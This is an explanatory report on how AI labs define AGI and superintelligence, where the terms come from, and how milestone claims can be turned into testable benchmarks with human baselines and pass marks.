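# How AI labs use the terms AGI and superintelligence, and how their claims can be checked

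## The two terms and the labs that use them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence usually means one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. Both terms come from a small literature about machines that nobody at the time knew how to build. Several of the largest AI companies now say they are trying to build one or the other, and in 2026 some of their leaders said it had arrived.

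Definitions of AGI differ a good deal. The brief *AGI*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists some definitions based on a system's abilities and others based on company profits or the growth of the world economy. The claim "we have reached AGI" can therefore be true under one lab's definition and false under another's.

### The labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Training such a model takes so much computing power and money that few frontier labs exist. Most belong to a large technology company or rely on one for computers.

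OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm and makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and also trains its own models. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024, and the company plans to build what its name describes.

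### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the phrase AGI. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) quotes his definition.

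Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. It could then design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Anyone checking a lab's claim to have a superintelligence of this kind can look for evidence that it designs AI systems better than the lab's own staff.

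"Artificial intelligence" originally meant general intelligence. Ten scientists met at Dartmouth College in 1956 for the workshop from which many people date the field, and their proposal covered every aspect of learning and intelligence. Bostrom recounts that early programs did well on small problems, but the methods often failed on larger ones, and enthusiasm and funding fell in the 1970s and again after the late 1980s. Private investors came to avoid anything with "artificial intelligence" in its name. Nearly all the systems in use when Bostrom wrote were narrow, meaning that each handled a limited range of tasks, so people who still wanted the general kind needed another term, AGI.

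The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud prepared in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper defines an advanced AGI as a system that matches or beats the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind at essentially any point in industrial or military operations. Gubrud added that such a system need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared whether it could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. OpenAI's later definition is similar because it concerns economically valuable work.

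The phrase spread by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he explained why he dropped it: narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like the phrase but used it anyway, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (He dates the book to 2005; other accounts give 2007.)

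Goertzel has doubts about each word in "artificial general intelligence", but his doubt about "general" matters most for later disputes. He points out that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. On a strict reading, nobody could build AGI, so a definition that a machine could meet needs a cut-off. The word "intelligence" is little help in choosing one, because it too has many definitions. Goertzel mentions a paper, co-written by Legg, that collects more than 70 of them.

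Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave superintelligence its modern meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. In his view, a network of computers could qualify, but a company or the scientific community could not, because neither is an intellect and both do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Like Gubrud, Bostrom left consciousness out of his definition. The wording people now quote most often comes from the second chapter of his 2014 book, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

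These definitions set a very high bar. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016, grades performance one domain at a time. A "par-human" system does about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" one beats all people most of the time, and most people all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" one beats everybody by a significant margin. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except where the best it can do is play perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe. By this standard, a single result can show only that a system is strongly superhuman at one thing, not that it is a superintelligence.

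Some sources treat the two terms as synonyms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Marine Corps University, begins its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence". There is also a looser political use. In September 2026 the news site Defense One published an explainer on President Trump's new name for AI; Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described him as trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. An official who uses "super intelligence" in this sense may simply mean AI, without claiming anything about how capable it is.

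### Terms for the evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark could consist of two hundred tax returns with known correct answers, with one point for each return the AI system completes correctly.

The harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test. On a test of preparing tax returns, for example, one harness might let the model look up tax tables and try each return five times, while another allows one try and no tables. The same model will probably score higher with the first harness, so two scores are hard to compare unless the testers report the harness for each.

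A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to the AI system. If thirty accountants average 90% on a set of tax returns and thirty students average 55%, a system that scores 70% is above the student baseline and below the accountant baseline. The definitions differ in which people they compare the machine to. Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Good's machine had to beat the cleverest person alive.

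Early AI research gives a reason for caution about any test in a restricted setting. According to Bostrom, when sceptics said that no machine could ever do some particular thing, the first AI researchers built a program that did it inside a "microworld", a small and well-defined domain. This proved that a machine could do the thing in principle, but the methods often failed on harder or more varied problems.

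A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a program such as Lean can check it step by step. For example, suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is one that equals 2*m* for some whole number *m*. If the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), also twice a whole number. Lean accepts the conclusion only if every line follows from the definitions and from rules it already has.

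Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Bostrom gives the example of a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. A search for a five-line proof has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to try, and a search for a 50-line proof has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer could not try that many, but a program can check a finished 50-line proof by going through its lines. An outsider can therefore confirm a formal proof without access to the AI system that produced it. A person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem that mathematicians care about, and how much help the system had.

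A research programme is a sustained line of work with a question, methods, people, resources and the authority to continue. In Japan's Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project of the 1980s, for example, government and industry funded a long effort to build massively parallel computers as a platform for AI, but it missed its objectives. A programme may not survive a researcher's departure, even though that researcher's proofs remain valid. A lab's prospects of reaching a milestone depend more on its programmes than on any one result.

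### Goals, forecasts and claims of achievement

A company that says "We are building superintelligence" is stating a goal. METR counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. An outsider can ask whether a company puts staff and money behind such a goal, but can't learn from the statement what the company's present systems can do.

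"Superintelligence is near" is a forecast, and nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, so his forecast can't be scored until about 2033. His hardware projection could be checked sooner, but his argument about software included no similar milestone. He estimated the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and projected that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008.

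Forecasts that give probabilities are even harder to prove wrong. The surveys in Bostrom's book gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If no such machine existed by 2022, that would be only weak evidence against experts who had put the chance at 10%. Bostrom observes that since the 1940s people have tended to expect such machines in about twenty years, with the expected date receding by a year every year. He suspects that forecasters favor twenty years because it is soon enough to attract attention but late enough to fall near the end of their careers. People who said that machines would "never" do some particular thing have also been wrong repeatedly, and Bostrom is right that early overconfidence is no evidence that the goal is impossible.

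"Superintelligence is here" is a claim of achievement. It is about a system that exists, so someone with a definition and enough access could test the claim today. Goals and forecasts can't be tested this way now.

Statements often combine claims about existing systems, goals and forecasts. For example, METR cites a VentureBeat report on Musk whose headline combines a goal (xAI's efforts) with a forecast (full AGI by 2029). Phrases such as "we now know how to build AGI" or "superintelligence is in sight" are harder to classify because they sound like announcements. If the speaker cannot name an existing system that the statement is about, it is a goal or a forecast.

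### An order of work for judging a claim

The definition comes first because it determines which evidence is relevant. Evidence that outsiders can reproduce comes next, followed by evidence they have to take on trust.

1. Find the definition that the speaker is using, with its date, in case the lab has since changed it.
2. Turn the definition into a test that the system could fail. If no result would count against the claim, there is nothing to verify.
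3. Find out what is at stake. A contract or a law may depend on the word, and a speaker who gains from the claim has a reason to prefer an easy definition. That is grounds for care, though the claim may still be true.
4. Look at the public evidence, chiefly benchmark scores, together with the harness and the human baseline behind each score.
5. Look for results that outsiders can check without access to the system, such as formal proofs.
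6. Weigh the evidence that exists only inside the lab, such as its records of how much of its own research AI systems carry out. Ask who outside the company has seen them.
7. Find out whether the people who did the work are still there, and whether those who remain have the knowledge, the resources and the authority to carry it on.

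## Finding out which definition a lab is using

The best place to find a lab's definition is in something the lab or its chief executive has published, such as a charter, research paper or essay, though even a single company may use several definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differences in definition.

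### OpenAI

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It published the Charter in April 2018 and still had this wording on its website in August 2026. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found the text unchanged since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy he checked.

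Nearly every term in OpenAI's definition can be read in more than one way. "Most" could mean most occupations, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at 60 of the 100 tasks in a small economy, but employers spend only 35% of their wage bill on those 60. The system is AGI if we count tasks, but not if we count wages. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in a job or the best one. Bricklaying and nursing are economically valuable, so the definition seems to include physical work, but a reader who assumes it covers only office work will require much less of a system. OpenAI also doesn't specify how long a system must work without help to be "highly autonomous", what test it must pass, or who decides whether it qualifies.

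The standard can also change over time, because when machines take over a task, its price usually falls and people move to other work. A system that outperforms humans at most of the paid work of 2018 might not outperform them at most of the paid work of 2030.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Nobody can tell whether that condition has been met without deciding what counts as AGI.

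In 2024 OpenAI also had a looser definition on its website. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or work. A system that beats nearly everyone at exam questions but can't finish a week-long project might meet this definition without meeting the Charter's.

OpenAI showed its staff a scale of progress towards AGI on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that summarised Bloomberg's report. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the names of the five levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced:

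1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education.
3. Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can aid in invention.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 at the time and believed it was approaching level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, which isn't obvious. Axios describes all five as levels of AGI, which would mean the chatbots of 2024 were already AGI at the lowest level. A system that meets the Charter's definition would probably need at least the autonomy of level 3. Level 5 seems to go beyond the Charter's definition, because an organization can do things that no single worker can.

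The levels also measure different abilities, and a system doesn't have to acquire them in order. For example, it might help to discover a new proof (level 4) but be too unreliable to handle somebody's affairs for several days (level 3). So if a lab says it has reached level 4, its system may still be unable to do everything at level 3.

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it neither defines AGI nor mentions the Charter, so it leaves the Charter's 2018 wording unchanged. The term "AGI" appears twice in Altman's text and 12 times in the Charter. He also uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" without defining them. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as less about AGI and more about power, which is consistent with those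 counts. Euronews (2026), which compared the two documents, highlighted Altman's view that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", which would make any single AGI threshold less important.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", but when asked about AGI he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches, a commentary site that takes both remarks from Axios, points out that the launch materials did not show how Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter. No test could show whether a system meets a spiritual concept, so anyone checking Brockman's claim has to use the Charter's definition, which he did not say he was using.

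### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the word AGI. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, explains in a footnote that he finds it imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model with six properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
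- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as video, a keyboard and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
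- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is much more specific than the Charter's definition of AGI, and parts of it are easy to check. In another footnote, he says his speed range is roughly what AI systems could already do in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He expected data centres to be large enough to run millions of copies by about 2027. The conditions on speed and number of copies are therefore easier to meet, and a dispute about whether powerful AI has arrived would mostly be about skill and autonomy.

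The conditions about skill are vaguer. Amodei does not list the "relevant fields" or say how many make up "most". There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so comparing an AI's intelligence with that of Nobel Prize winners can only be figurative in those fields. He also uses a different comparison group, the most capable humans, for work at a computer.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition, unchanged in substance, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay also describes a thought experiment that sets a higher bar. It imagines 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it drops the definition's restriction to "most relevant fields". Fortune (2026) repeated the image of a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and readers who know the essay only from such reports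 could easily mistake the thought experiment for the definition. In either case Amodei was making a forecast, that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be much further off.

### Google DeepMind

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) defines both terms. Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers wrote it, including Shane Legg, who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. The paper uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which matches "Competent AGI" in "Levels of AGI", an earlier DeepMind grid. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks".

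DeepMind's bar for AGI is low in one way, because it compares systems with the median human. The median human is not a lawyer, a programmer or a nurse, and would do badly at most tasks in those jobs. A system could beat the median human at tax law and still be worse than every tax lawyer. If "humans" in OpenAI's Charter means the people who do the work, such a system would count as progress towards DeepMind's AGI but not OpenAI's.

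Their bar for ASI is very high. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date of the technology because human performance improves with better tools. Without a fixed date, the experts could in principle build an ASI and use it to solve the problem. The definition also excludes systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo.

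Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, in which a system is an ASI if it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it might be much harder to meet. They also thought it misleading, since people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

Both definitions draw on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of general intelligence. It adds up a system's performance on every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. A task's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program can calculate *K* for every task, so nobody can work out the exact score of a real system. The authors use the score only as a guide. They argue that it makes intelligence a continuum,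 and that precise thresholds for AGI and ASI therefore matter little for their purpose of discussing how one might lead to the other. But without a precise threshold, it is hard to check whether a particular system qualifies as AGI or ASI.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether a system that surpasses whole research fields but can't repair a pipe would count as ASI. Its definition of AGI covers "cognitive" tasks, while its definition of ASI covers virtually all domains of human activity, and it leaves forecasts about robotics out of scope.

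They place a system between AGI and ASI if it matches experts across a broad set of tasks but doesn't surpass them. Amodei's "powerful AI" is at least that good, and it might qualify as ASI because of the number of copies. One million copies working at ten times human speed for a year would do ten million person-years of work, while 50,000 experts working for ten years would do 500,000. This comparison favors the AI, because a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

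### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that everyone will have one that helps them achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and be a better friend. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to others in the industry, that superintelligence should automate all valuable work.

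The letter describes the system's purpose but doesn't specify how capable it must be. An assistant far less capable than its user could still help with most of the things on Zuckerberg's list. For example, a reminder to phone a friend on her birthday may make someone a better friend. His best clue about capability is a remark that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and he gives no measurement of that improvement.

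He wrote about the subject again on 10 August 2026 in *The Future Is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,500 words. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that he described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" and helps with things like sleep, weight training and baking. ThePrint, an Indian news site, also describes systems that work continuously for individuals. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 12 uses of "personal superintelligence" and 23 of "balance of power", and concluded that the essay is about who decides rather than what the systems do.

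Press explanations are poor evidence of what a lab means by a term, because journalists may supply their own definition when the lab gives none. The Tom's Guide article *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* explains superintelligence as Meta's word for AGI, and AGI as AI with "its own independent consciousness". Zuckerberg's letter doesn't mention consciousness, and Gubrud and Bostrom both deliberately left it out of their definitions.

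### Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Microsoft uses the term "humanist superintelligence" in its announcement *Towards humanist superintelligence*, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites. "Humanist" describes the system's relation to people. A system of almost any ability could be humanist in that sense, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether Microsoft has built a humanist superintelligence.

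The only product Safe Superintelligence intends to sell is a safe superintelligence, so it has less reason than its rivals to announce intermediate milestones. If it announces that the product is ready, it will be claiming both that the system is superintelligent and that it is safe, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Musk's predictions for AI tend to be clearer about dates than about definitions. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on AGI predictions, cites a headline in which Musk expects "smarter-than-humans AI in 2 years". It is unclear from the headline which humans the AI would surpass, or at what, and a system smarter than the median adult could arrive many years before one smarter than every human. "Full AGI", from a headline about xAI that METR cites, is no more precise.

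### The definitions compared

The table compares six descriptions from four labs.

| Term and source | What the system must do | Comparison group | Speed and copies | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans" | No condition | Apparently included |
| AGI: OpenAI, website, 2024 | Be "generally smarter" | "Humans" | No condition | Unclear |
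| Powerful AI: Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Expert thinking and remote work lasting up to weeks | Nobel Prize winners and the most capable humans | 10 to 100 times human speed; millions of copies | Only through tools and robots |
| AGI: Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Most cognitive tasks | Median human | No condition | Excluded |
| ASI: Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | About ten times faster or more; copies allowed | Unclear |
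| Personal superintelligence: Meta, 2025 | Help people with their own goals | None | One for each person | Unclear |

None of the six names anyone to decide whether a system qualifies. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did call for an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, but Willison concludes that the contract's AGI clause ended in April 2026.

A system might beat the typical adult at most written tasks but lose track of any project after a day and be unable to move objects. DeepMind's researchers would probably count it as AGI. It wouldn't meet the Charter's definition, because it is not highly autonomous, and it wouldn't count as powerful AI or ASI. It might already count as a personal superintelligence if its users find it helpful.

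### From AGI to superintelligence

Meta made the most visible change of vocabulary in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 30 June that Zuckerberg had reorganised the company's AI work and made Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. The new organisation was called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the letter on personal superintelligence followed a month later. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team that November. But the word wasn't new to AI companies. Lockwood records OpenAI saying in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years.

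Some critics regard this vocabulary as marketing. AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s. It says the term was at first shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later became "central to their marketing efforts". *Meta*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that Meta reinvented itself first around the metaverse and then around superintelligence, at a time when 52% of US online adults felt more negatively about social media than they had a year earlier. Meta would have had a reason to want a new identity whether or not its AI systems had improved. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes Altman's 2026 text as a justification for some of OpenAI's more unusual business decisions.

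Labs also have a technical reason to change terms. Genewein and colleagues note that current AI models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Asking whether a model is AGI is therefore a poor way to tell two strong models apart, because both may be far above the median human at some tasks and below at others. Labs also need a word for systems well beyond AGI. Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term", according to a CNBC headline that Lockwood cites, and Amodei had stopped using the term by 2024.

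"Superintelligence" is an improvement on "AGI" only if the speaker attaches a threshold to it, and Fortune noted in June 2025 that it had no agreed formal definition either. The DeepMind paper describes a threshold, although nobody could run the comparison with tens of thousands of experts that it involves, while Zuckerberg doesn't give one. The technical explanation for choosing the word is therefore fairly convincing for the DeepMind paper, but Meta's use of it looks more like branding. A company could also define a term carefully and still choose it because it sells, so a clear definition doesn't prove motive. OpenAI kept its old definition of AGI, but its president announced the "AGI era" without applying it.

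### Questions to put to a milestone claim

1. Where did the speaker or the company define the term, and when? If the company has several definitions, as OpenAI did in 2024, ask which one the speaker means. A definition from a newspaper or another lab is no substitute.
2. Has the wording changed? Compare the current page with an archived copy from before the claim.
3. What does the definition measure? Paid work, cognitive tasks, speed and number of copies can give different answers for the same system.
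4. Who are the humans in the comparison? Ask whether they are typical adults, people trained for the task, the best in the world or a large organisation.
5. Does physical work count? If the speaker excludes it, check whether the published definition does too.
6. What do "most" and "virtually all" count, and who drew up the list?
7. How much help did the system have? The answer should cover how long it worked alone, how many copies ran and whether people chose among its results.
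8. Who decides that the system qualifies? If it's the company itself, ask what evidence would have led it to say no.

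## Turning a definition into a test that can be failed

Nobody can check a claim to have reached AGI until somebody has turned the definition into a measurement with a pass mark. Suppose a lab says that its AI system does office work better than people. Someone who wants to test this has five decisions to make:

1. Choose the tasks. The tester could draw 500 at random from the records of real offices, so that nobody can pick the ones the system does well.
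2. Choose the people to compare it with. They could be office workers with at least two years' experience of the task.
3. Set a pass mark for each task. The system could pass a task if it does better than at least half of those workers.
4. Choose a rule for combining the results. The claim could count as true if the system passes at least 90% of the tasks.
5. Decide who runs the test. An outside organisation could keep the tasks secret until the day and publish the results whatever they are.

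If the system passes only 449 of the 500 tasks, it fails, and the claim is false by this test, however impressive those 449 passes are.

Another tester could defend different numbers, but testers should choose them before seeing any results, because anyone who knows the score can set the pass mark above or below it. People have often raised the standard after a machine met it. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, GPT-4.5 decisively passed such a test in 2025, and the result barely made the news.

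*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives detailed advice on most of these decisions. It recommends keeping the tasks private, because a system that saw the answers in training may remember them, and having an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. People and AI systems should get the same instructions and tools. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems fail some easy tasks. The paper proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

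Their protocol covers ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, the tester calculates the percentage of the human sample that the system beats, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. Each percentile needs a margin of error, partly because the same system can do a task well once and badly the next time. The authors think the benchmarks available in March 2026 were not good enough for this. They found large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

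### The total behind a percentage

Suppose that half of all paid work is done on computers, and that a system beats humans at 80% of that work and at no other work. It then beats them at 80% × 50% = 40% of all paid work. A lab could accurately announce either percentage, but the system meets the "most economically valuable work" condition in OpenAI's Charter only if "work" means computer work rather than all paid work.

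This system could never pass the stricter version by getting better at computer work. Even if it beat humans at all computer work, that would be exactly half of paid work, not "most" of it. Whether physical work counts therefore determines the result before anyone runs a test.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, proposed a grid with two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from 2023.

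| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
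| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and many articles still use that name.

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill. A system at the 90th percentile in contract drafting does it better than 90% of the adults who can draft a contract. Competent AGI is therefore a higher standard than the "median human" of Genewein and colleagues, and the two match only roughly.

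A system earns a general rating, such as Competent AGI, only if it performs at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, such as mathematics, so they rated them Emerging AGI. They thought that many other definitions of AGI matched Competent AGI, but that the definition in OpenAI's 2018 Charter was closer to Exceptional AGI. A lab that announces AGI because its system is Competent may therefore be two levels short of the Charter's definition.

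Physical skills add to a system's generality in this scheme, but AGI doesn't require them. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI doesn't require them either, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. In their scheme, AGI does require metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. By contrast, a system could fail a test of earnings, such as the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, simply because regulators kept it off the market.

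The grid gives a comparison group and a pass mark for each task, but Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark or list of tasks. They are also inconsistent about what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, yet elsewhere they write of "most" tasks and "the majority" of a benchmark. A system that is Competent at 60% of tasks could count as Competent AGI if the threshold is a majority, but fall well short if it is a very high percentage.

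They are clearer about how to show that a system is *not* AGI at some level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, which would make it harder for a lab to prepare its system. Taken literally, this way of ruling out AGI conflicts with the "most tasks" rule, which lets a system fail some tasks and still qualify. A critic who finds a failure should therefore check how many other tasks it affects. An inability to remember anything from last week affects far more jobs than an inability to solve one kind of word puzzle.

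Level 5 is also difficult to test because it is impossible to compare a system with everyone. Suppose a system beats 1,000 randomly chosen members of a profession. If 0.3% of the profession could beat the system, the chance that a random 1,000 would include none of them is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Beating all 1,000 is therefore good evidence that no more than about 0.3% of the profession is better than the system. In a profession of a million, that could still be 3,000 people. Burnell and colleagues similarly stop at the 99th percentile because it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around the best score in a sample. In chess and Go, a system can play the world's best players, but most skills have no world champion to test against.

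The grid's measure of generality is also coarse, because it has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports this objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead offer five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

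*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities follows Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Its tasks come from the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims.

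Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points. The table gives an example task for each ability and the paper's scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
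| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
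| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding other people's mental states 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 got half marks for induction, nothing for adaptation (which involves working out an unstated rule from feedback) and full marks for the other three, for a total of 7 out of 10.

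The authors describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and a person grades the system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They advise graders to reword questions in case a company has trained its system on the originals. They argue that this approach makes the definition more robust than an automatic benchmark, but accept that different graders may arrive at different scores. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore say who graded the system.

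The pass mark is 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks on all ten abilities. Below that, a high total can include a low score on one ability, so a system described as nearly AGI because it scores 90% may still have a major weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Many graduates would presumably fall short.

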